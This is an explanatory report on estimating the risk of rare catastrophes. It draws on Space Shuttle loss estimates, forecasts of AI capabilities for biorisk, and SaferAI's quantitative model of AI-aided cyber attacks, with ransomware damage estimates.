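NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two of those flights killed their crews: Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

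In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analyst Hamlin (2011) used the Shuttle's latest PRA and 30 years of flight experience to work out in retrospect what the risk had really been at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives the first and last of these results, which appear below with Feynman's figures and the formal estimates that Benjamin and colleagues collected.

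| Estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, reported after Challenger | Confidence in the vehicle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers, reported after Challenger | Working knowledge | About 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | The Wiggins approach with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
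| NASA, 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998 | Similar, but without integrating the parts of the vehicle | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003–2010 | Full PRA | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hamlin, for the first flight | Full PRA with hindsight | 1 in 12 |
| Hamlin, for flight STS-133 in 2011 | Full PRA with hindsight | 1 in 90 |

If 1 in 12 is right, the managers' figure was too low by a factor of about 8,000 and the engineers' by about 8. Weatherwax's estimate was within a factor of 3, though he had much less information than Hamlin. The estimates from the 1990s can't be compared directly with 1 in 12, because NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then.

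The flight record alone does not show that 1 in 12 is right. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites a newspaper's account of an earlier version of the study, which put the risk per flight at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of exactly one loss is about 19% at those rates and 20% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100. The early record therefore fits both about equally well, and the case for the higher figure depends on what engineers later learned about the hardware. The record is strong evidence against the managers' estimate, since at their rate the chance of any loss in 25 flights was 1 in 4,000.

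The engineers learned mostly about two hazards. Challenger broke up because hot gas got past an O-ring, a seal in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters, and ruptured the external fuel tank. Columbia broke up during reentry because insulating foam from its external tank had punctured the edge of a wing during launch, which let hot gas into the wing.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main hazards. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and that the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Between those two changes, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. Far more debris then hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. The Shuttle had been flying for well over a decade by then. Even after that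 much experience, a change made for unrelated reasons can quickly put a well-informed assessment out of date.

In the newspaper's account, the Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That may be true of the exact figure, but Benjamin and colleagues note that, before each accident, people at NASA knew that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the Shuttle. They call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. They blame poor checking of models, such as the one that predicted foam damage, and overconfidence after earlier successes. Feynman had seen the same overconfidence in NASA's flight reviews, where reviewers often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had survived it.

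Some faults were unknown when the Shuttle first flew. In September 1981, five months after the first flight, a crew in a simulator practised an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out, and the four primary flight computers froze. Orr, who worked on the software, explains that the fault had been present on the first flight but appeared only if the third engine failed about a second after the second. A backup system took over in the simulator. At the time of the Challenger accident, the primary software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years, most of them presumably harmless. NASA later added software to the Shuttle's PRA, partly because of Orr's analysis. Hamlin's retrospective estimates a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would have killed the crew on the first flight, making it the seventh-largest risk.

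### Allowances for unknown and underappreciated risks

Project managers routinely hold a reserve for costs, delays and extra weight. Benjamin and colleagues point out that safety policies for spacecraft and reactors did not require a similar reserve for calculated accident probabilities. Nobody can directly see that a risk is five times larger than calculated, the way a manager can see a budget overrun as it happens. In its report for 2014, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, and called for a healthy margin.

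Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the margin should be. They express it as a ratio to the known risk, which a full PRA supplies:

Total risk at first use = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

| Margin ratio | Total risk compared with known risk | Type of system | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Several launch vehicles after 125 flights |
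| About 1 | 2 times | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | 3 times | New technology with moderate time pressure and no priority for safety, or with greater time pressure but safety first | Atlas rocket |
| About 4 | 5 times | New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space Shuttle |
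| Up to 9 | Up to 10 times | New technology, extreme time pressure and safety well behind cost or schedule | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

If an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a new spacecraft's first flight, the known risk in the PRA must be at most 1 in 500 for a project that resembles the Shuttle. For a project run like the early Soviet rockets, it must be at most 1 in 1,000.

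The ratios come mainly from rocket launches. Among nineteen launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the earliest launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Part of this fourfold difference comes from ordinary improvements in technology, so Benjamin and colleagues separated known from unknown risks for individual rockets. The initial risk from all sources was about 3 times the known risk for Atlas and about 10 times for Molniya and Soyuz. For Delta, which engineers developed from the earlier Thor rocket, the two risks were about equal. That implies a margin ratio of 0 for Delta, although the guidelines use it as the example for a ratio of 1, perhaps out of caution.

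The Shuttle's ratio involves more judgement. One of the paper's authors took the retrospective PRA and replaced the early risks from booster failure and foam with present-day values, as if the two accidents had never happened. Just before Challenger, the total risk was then about 5 times the known risk. But present-day values reflect NASA's later repairs. A careful analyst in 1985 who had heard about the O-rings might have used higher values, which would have made the ratio smaller. The evidence from outside spaceflight is weaker still. It includes the three reactor accidents and data on how aircraft parts and army equipment became more reliable with use. The initial risk was up to 12 times the mature risk in the aircraft data and up to 6 times in the army data. Benjamin and colleagues assume that better technology halves these figures, which gives ratios of total to known risk of about 6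 and 3.

They also estimate that a launch vehicle's total risk halves after about 40 flights, because engineers fix each fault once it appears. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps rather than along a smooth curve, with little improvement before Challenger. An operator should therefore probably get credit for the faults it has found and fixed rather than for the number of flights.

Nothing in the table depends directly on how much of the system the designers have specified. Before its first flight, the Shuttle was a finished vehicle with complete drawings, fully defined by the standards of a cost estimate, but most of the risk estimates were still far too low. A grade for definition would not have revealed this, but a note that the vehicle had never flown might have. The error could be larger for a system that exists only as a plan. Benjamin and colleagues say their ratios apply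 only when a full PRA has estimated the known risk, and they offer no ratio for an analysis that deliberately leaves out important sources of risk.

These cases also show why an assessor should raise a new spacecraft's risk estimate before putting an accuracy range around it. If a PRA gives a risk of 1 in 500 and the assessor reports a range of ten times in either direction, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, a reader will assume that the true risk is as likely to be below 1 in 500 as above it. Even AACE's lopsided cost ranges assume equal odds on either side of the estimate. But if the project is like the Shuttle, the best estimate is 1 in 100, and if it is like the early Soviet rockets, the best estimate is 1 in 50, the top of the range.

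Boyer recounts that NASA tried PRA on the Apollo Moon programme in the 1960s, decided that the estimated risk was too high and gave up on quantitative risk assessment until after the Challenger accident. An organisation that discards estimates it finds too pessimistic will tend to be left with optimistic ones, even if its analysts are unbiased.

For AI, the direction of this correction is probably more useful than its size, because the multipliers come from machines that mostly fail by accident, not from software that people deliberately misuse. PRA for AI already takes the highest estimate when assessors disagree, so multiplying its result by five could count some of the same uncertainty twice.

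## AI models not yet trained: assessments based on capability forecasts

A developer deciding whether to train a new AI model has no model to inspect or test, only a plan, a budget and its experience with earlier models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends assessing the risk even at this stage. The memo followed a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a common standard for risk tiers. It proposes that developers place each advanced system in a preliminary tier before pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. They would check the tier at several points during pretraining, after it, after any later training, and whenever a released system or the threats around it changed substantially.

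### What a developer knows before training

Before training begins, the developer has usually decided how much computation to use, what data to train on and how to build the model. It also has test results from earlier models, but much of the rest is guesswork.

| | What the developer usually knows | What it usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Planned compute, data and architecture | Which skills the model will have, and how much later training will add |
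| Deployment | How it released earlier models | The new model's users, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Threat model | Past attacks and broad routes to harm | Which attackers will get access, and how they will use it |

Caputo and colleagues think the first row is enough to predict most high-risk models' capabilities reasonably well. They make exceptions for models that specialise in fields such as biology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons, and for "reasoning" models, which do better when they use more compute to work out an answer. The second exception now covers the leading models.

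### Forecasting the loss

The case for prediction rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simplified notation is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers estimate E and the constants A, B, a and b from smaller models.

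Compute, C, is proportional to N × D, because the model processes every piece of data with its parameters. On a fixed budget, a bigger model therefore has to train on less data. At the best split, N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Both fractions in the formula then shrink at the same rate, which leaves a formula in compute alone, where K is another constant:

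L = E + K/C^(ab/(a+b))

As an invented example, suppose a and b are both 0.3, which makes the exponent on C 0.15, and the minimum loss, E, is 1.7. A small trial model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.8 above the minimum. With 100 times the compute, that excess halves to 0.4 and the loss is 2.1. With 10,000 times the compute, the excess halves again to 0.2 and the loss is 1.9.

Suppose the developer has slightly misjudged the exponent, and the true value is 0.14 or 0.16. The loss after the 10,000-fold increase would then be about 1.92 or 1.88, close to the forecast of 1.9. But at this scale, a developer would need about 3.4 times as much compute to lower the loss from 1.92 to 1.88, so a small error in the forecast loss can correspond to a considerable difference in model size.

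Researchers have made large mistakes about how to scale models. In 2020, an influential study by Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. Developers followed this advice and, as Lourie and colleagues recount, trained their early language models on too little data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

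Lourie and colleagues blame much of the unreliability of small experiments on poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to new data. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

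The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose with model size, from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A leading developer can start from much larger models than these, so its forecasts of loss may be better. Still, the test model was only about eight times the size of the largest one used to fit the law, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

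### From loss to dangerous skills

A developer worried about biological weapons wants to know, for instance, whether the model could help a beginner fix a failed virology experiment. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and virology is a tiny part of that text, so the model could become much better at virology while its loss barely changes.

Tasks with many steps also make forecasting harder. Suppose an attack takes 20 independent steps and fails if any one of them does. A model that completes each step 80% of the time would succeed in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it would succeed in 12%, at 95% in 36% and at 99% in 82%. An assessor who forecasts the success rate per step to within a few percentage points can still be badly wrong about the success rate of the whole attack.

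Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. This is useful for comparing designs. It helps less with a new leading model, because the developer usually hopes for a lower loss than any existing model has reached, so there is no model with the same loss to examine. The developer may well change the training data too.

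To see how often performance on particular tasks follows a predictable curve, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if performance improved smoothly and fell close to a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, performance did one of the following as the loss fell:

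- got worse;
- rose and fell;
- improved, but very noisily;
- showed no trend;
- changed little at first and then improved sharply.

The last pattern is the most worrying for safety, since tests on smaller models would give little warning of a dangerous skill.

The curve for a given task can also change between studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two projects. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend, but only because its models had very similar losses. A developer that tests a narrow range of models could likewise wrongly conclude that a skill doesn't improve with scale.

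The 39% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a leading developer's forecast would fail. The tasks were established benchmarks of general ability, all 46 results came from a single project, and a task could count as irregular even if a more complicated curve would have fitted it. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods might solve some of these problems. OpenAI's 2023 forecasts for GPT-4 were an early attempt to predict performance directly from inputs such as compute, and researchers have since had steadier results by predicting it from the loss. In their 2026 review of the field, Lourie and colleagues still describe the results as mixed, and say that choosing a task's scoring method carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

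Lourie, Hu and Cho also counted how many curves had each shape but didn't measure how far a forecast would have missed, so their result can't be turned into an accuracy range like the ones AACE publishes for cost estimates. It does show that a developer should check whether a particular skill has scaled predictably before relying on a forecast of it.

### A test of expert forecasts

Developers can also ask experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Researchers asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios in which large language models had reached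 certain capabilities by early 2026.

One scenario assumed that an AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Other scenarios assumed that AI had enabled some share of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
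| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, the median estimate is slightly lower for helping half of all non-experts to make a virus than for doing well on a test, although the first seems much more dangerous. The difference is small, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. Even so, the order suggests that the experts could more easily tell that a capability would make things worse than today than rank dangerous capabilities against each other.

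The confidence intervals in the institute's summary show how precisely the survey estimated the medians, but not how much individual experts disagreed. A later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a better idea of that disagreement. It asked 77 forecasters a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half of the forecasters disagreed by a factor of up to 200.

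Nobody can check these probabilities until at least 2028, and one year without an epidemic would prove little. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were easier to check. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME magazine, and most of the experts expected the capabilities it covered to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the best team of virologists on the test, at least five years earlier than the typical forecast.

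Some of this error was about what existing AI systems could already do. TIME reports that Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was already testing AI systems for this capability without the forecasters' knowledge. Developers can often learn more by testing an existing model than by polling experts about the next one.

### An error in the other direction

Parry and colleagues found that forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week controlled trial with 153 novices in mid-2025. Some had only the internet, while the others also had several AI models, including some without biosecurity safeguards. The trial mainly measured how many could complete three basic laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing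 a harmless type of virus. The forecasters predicted the success rates before the results came in.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. That is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the results are well below the forecast of 27%. The trial is also weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

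When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved much closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than independent agreement would be.

The two surveys cast doubt on the figure of 1.5%. An AI had matched the virologists by April 2025, so the risk should have risen fivefold if the experts' conditional estimates were right. The second survey came after that, since Active Site first approached the institute about it in August 2025, yet the survey's median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3%. The surveys had different mixes of participants, and some people in the second may not have known about the virology result or may have expected good safeguards. But a high score on the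 test may also matter less than the first group thought. The trial supports that explanation, since access to AI models gave novices no measurable advantage in the laboratory.

These errors would be hard to correct with a multiplier, which Benjamin and colleagues suggest for new spacecraft. The experts were too slow to expect high test scores and too quick to expect practical help, so raising every estimate would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse.

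### Assuming the capability

Assessors can avoid forecasting the model's capabilities by assuming them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one threat model, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Other researchers have made similar estimates for cyber attacks with hypothetical future models.

Righetti breaks the threat into six quantities: the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. In a controlled trial, the assumed AI would let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also help people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

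| | Annual probability without the capabilities | Annual probability with them |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Median of eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' 90% range | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Their estimates are similar to Righetti's but only partly independent, because the reviewers had read the analysis first.

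For a model that doesn't exist yet, an assessor also needs to estimate the chance that it will have these capabilities. If Righetti's two central estimates are treated as simple probabilities, a 10% chance gives a combined risk of about 0.24% a year (0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 1.0%), and a 90% chance gives about 0.92%. Moving from 10% to 90% therefore multiplies the estimate by about four, while Righetti's range with the capabilities assumed spans a factor of nearly 90. On these figures, most of the uncertainty comes from the attackers and the epidemic, and would remain even with a perfect forecast of whether the model would reach the threshold.

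This comparison somewhat understates the value of forecasting, because a model could go well past the threshold. If AI could also help discover dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer planning a new model should put some of its effort into the threat model, which it can study before training starts. Caputo and colleagues make the related point that governments may be better placed than AI companies to estimate what malicious groups can do.

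### Planning, security and the decision to train

A rough forecast is good enough for decisions that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Caputo and colleagues recommend protecting a high-risk model's weights, the learned values of its parameters, against theft as soon as development begins. The developer wastes some money on security if the model turns out to be harmless, but can't undo the theft of a dangerous one.

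The same reasoning applies to tests. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, plus the time to design it and recruit people. A developer that waits for worrying results before preparing such a trial may be under pressure to release the model before the trial ends. Caputo and colleagues also want developers to use the forecast to plan later safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

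A written forecast also makes tests during pretraining more informative. If the partly trained model does better than the developer predicted, the forecast was probably too low and the developer should add precautions. A result that matches the forecast is only limited reassurance, because later training and the software that people build around a model can add capabilities that no test during pretraining would reveal.

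The preliminary tier itself is harder to use. Caputo and colleagues recommend "safety buffers", which put borderline systems in the higher tier, and say that the buffer should grow with the measurement error and the severity of the risk. This is sensible when the error is moderate. But the top of Righetti's range is about 13 times the central figure, so a buffer that covered it would put many quite different models in the highest tier, mostly because the developer knew little about them.

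Such an assessment can settle whether to train a model only if the limit on acceptable risk falls outside the estimated range. Suppose that a developer or regulator would accept at most a 0.5% annual chance of an epidemic from the attacks that Righetti studied. That limit falls within the range of 0.15% to 13%, so the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. A limit below 0.15% would rule the model out, and hardly anyone would accept a limit above 13%. The range also leaves out safeguards, which could lower the risk considerably. Righetti presents such estimates as one input to high-stakes decisions, and expects that people will have to make those decisions under uncertainty that further research can't remove.

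A developer can still use a forecast-based risk estimate to justify starting training if it splits training into smaller decisions, just as companies with a Class 5 cost estimate pay only for more design work. The developer could commit to training up to the first checkpoint, with the weights secured and the tests ready, and then decide whether to continue. This limits the sources of harm mainly to theft, leaks and the developer's own use of the model, whatever the law requires before release.

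A company can define a chemical plant almost completely on paper before building it, but an AI developer has to build much of a model to find out what it can do. By then, the developer has spent much of the money and has a strong reason to finish, so it should decide before training begins which test results would make it stop.

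## AI-aided cyber attacks: a risk model with a specified threat

Righetti estimated the risk of bioterrorism by assuming an AI capability and working through the attack. SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, has done something similar for cyber attacks in much more detail. Its researchers specified who attacks whom and by which steps, but they described the AI only by its scores on two sets of test tasks. By contrast, a developer that has just trained a model can usually test it as much as it likes but has to guess who will misuse it.

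*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, but calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet.

### Six steps and nine scenarios

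The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each factor, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given score.
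6. Combine the answers into a range for the annual damage.

The estimate for each scenario is a product of four factors:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An "attacker" here can be a whole gang. By separating the factors, SaferAI can distinguish an AI that draws new criminals into ransomware from one that helps existing gangs attack more often, succeed more often or do more damage.

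The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, of which SaferAI kept nine. The table uses RAND's scale of attackers, which runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: one amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the bank details on an invoice |
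| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to collect passwords and sell them |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
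| OC3 | Firms with 75–250 employees | Ransomware, with data theft |
| OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware, with data theft |
| OC4: a leading state-level institution | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | A large electricity company serving several US states | Sabotage |
| OC5: a leading state's top cyber unit | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Spying with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

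SaferAI favoured common attacks and dropped unrealistic or repetitive ones. It also dropped attacks where it expected AI to make little difference. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the average effect of AI across the nine scenarios probably overstates its effect on cybercrime in general.

### Ransomware against small firms, without AI

Murray and colleagues publish the full working for the fifth scenario. The attackers are "affiliates", who rent ransomware from a larger criminal group and share the proceeds. They break into a firm through a known flaw in its internet-facing software, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand money. The firm has only basic defences.

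The researchers estimated the number of such gangs by starting with about 700 affiliates worldwide. They assumed that about 200 of these are gangs of around ten people, that 80 of the 200 attack firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that roughly ten of the 32 get in through software flaws. Their 90% range is 1 to 40.

They estimated the number of attempts per gang per year in three ways. Staff time would allow about 150, records of successful attacks imply about 350, and a gang that wanted one paid ransom a month would need about 400. They gave more weight to the staff-time figure and settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

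An attempt succeeds only if all nine steps work. The most likely values for each step's chance of success are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for finding the important systems, 65% for spreading to them, 90% for collecting data, 90% for keeping control of the malware, 85% for sending the data out and 80% for encrypting the firm's systems. Each probability assumes that the previous step worked, so multiplying them gives the whole attempt about a 6.4% chance of success.

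A success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is $550,000. The estimate is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that the gangs would collect around $20 million of this in ransoms. That seems plausible given that ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. The check is weak because five or ten times as much would also fit within the global figure.

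### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine agreed. They made estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again. For each of ten factors, they considered five AIs of increasing ability, each described by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. For each AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert therefore gave 50 sets of answers per round. According to SaferAI's forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

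The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs, and their disagreement grew as the AI got stronger. In the workshop, some argued that the main barrier to becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, once a leading ransomware operation, had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. More tests of the AI would not settle this disagreement about how criminals organise themselves.

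Because human experts were slow and expensive, SaferAI collected their estimates for only this scenario. For all nine scenarios, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times as large.

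Murray and colleagues show the human totals only in charts. The first column of the table below shows the researchers' own baseline, and the other two show the simulated experts' estimates. Each cell gives the most likely value, then the 5th to 95th percentile range where available.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
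| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($8.8m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The entries in the last row aren't comparable, which is why late-2025 AI seems to make no difference there. The first is a product of most likely values, while the others are the peaks of skewed distributions. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way as the first entry gives about $260 million for late-2025 AI and $590 million for the stronger AI, or roughly 2.5 and 6 times the baseline. These products are not proper averages, as Murray and colleagues point out, but all three are at least calculated the same way.

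The human experts became less certain as the AI became more hypothetical. Even adjusted for the larger totals, the extremes of their estimates moved further from the middle at each level. This makes sense, because the experts had seen what existing AI could do, but nobody had seen an AI that solved every task. The simulated experts did not follow this pattern. Their range widened in dollars, but the ratio of its top to its bottom fell from about 200 to about 100, so they may be too confident about the cases that are hardest to check.

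Estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges in these scenarios than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

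### How the uncertainties combine

An invented example shows how much an assessor gains by defining one factor better. Suppose the central estimate of annual damage is $100 million, and each of the four factors has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the damage would be 3⁴ = 81 times the central estimate. This would rarely happen, because some errors usually cancel others.

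Suppose also that the factors are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Four equal variances add up to four times one of them, and the spread is the square root of the variance, so the total has twice the spread of a single factor on the logarithmic scale. The uncertainty of the total is then:

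3^√4 = 9 times in either direction

The 90% range for annual damage is therefore about $11 million to $900 million. If the assessor finds out one factor exactly, three uncertain factors remain:

3^√3 ≈ 6.7 times in either direction

The range narrows considerably, to about $15–670 million, but is still too wide for many decisions. Settling a second factor would reduce the uncertainty to 4.7-fold, and settling a third to 3-fold.

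In practice, some factors are much more uncertain than others. For factors with uncertainties f₁, f₂ and so on, the same reasoning gives:

ln(total uncertainty) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

Applying this roughly to SaferAI's baseline gives an uncertainty of a factor of about 13 in either direction, before AI has any effect. The number of gangs, which ranges from 1 to 40, accounts for about half of the variance. Knowing that number exactly would cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 6, while perfect knowledge of the AI would not reduce it. An AI developer that wants a better estimate might therefore learn more from police records or ransomware investigators than from more tests.

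SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation instead of this formula because its experts' ranges are often lopsided. In each run, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times. SaferAI also measured how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty in all nine scenarios, and found that settling any single factor would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

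### Narrow scenarios and total risk

An assessor can also reduce uncertainty by asking a narrower question. It is easier to estimate how often gangs of ten break into mid-sized firms through software flaws than how much damage all ransomware does. But each detail that makes the question easier excludes some attacks. SaferAI narrowed its question from 700 affiliates to ten gangs, whose $20 million in ransoms is about 2.5% of the global total for 2024.

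Real attackers often don't fit one scenario either. The Rhysida affiliate used both leaked passwords and an unpatched flaw, and only the second route belongs in this scenario. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was once known for both stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly only steals it. A group that makes this change no longer fits the scenario, though it still does plenty of harm.

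A developer deciding whether to release a model probably wants to know about total damage. In the invented example, the assessor might narrow the scenario to remove one uncertain factor, which reduces the uncertainty from 9 times to 6.7 times. To get back to the total, they have to divide by the scenario's share of all cyber damage. If that share is also uncertain by 3 times in either direction, the uncertainty returns to 9 times. This doesn't matter if the assessor only wants to know about the narrow scenario.

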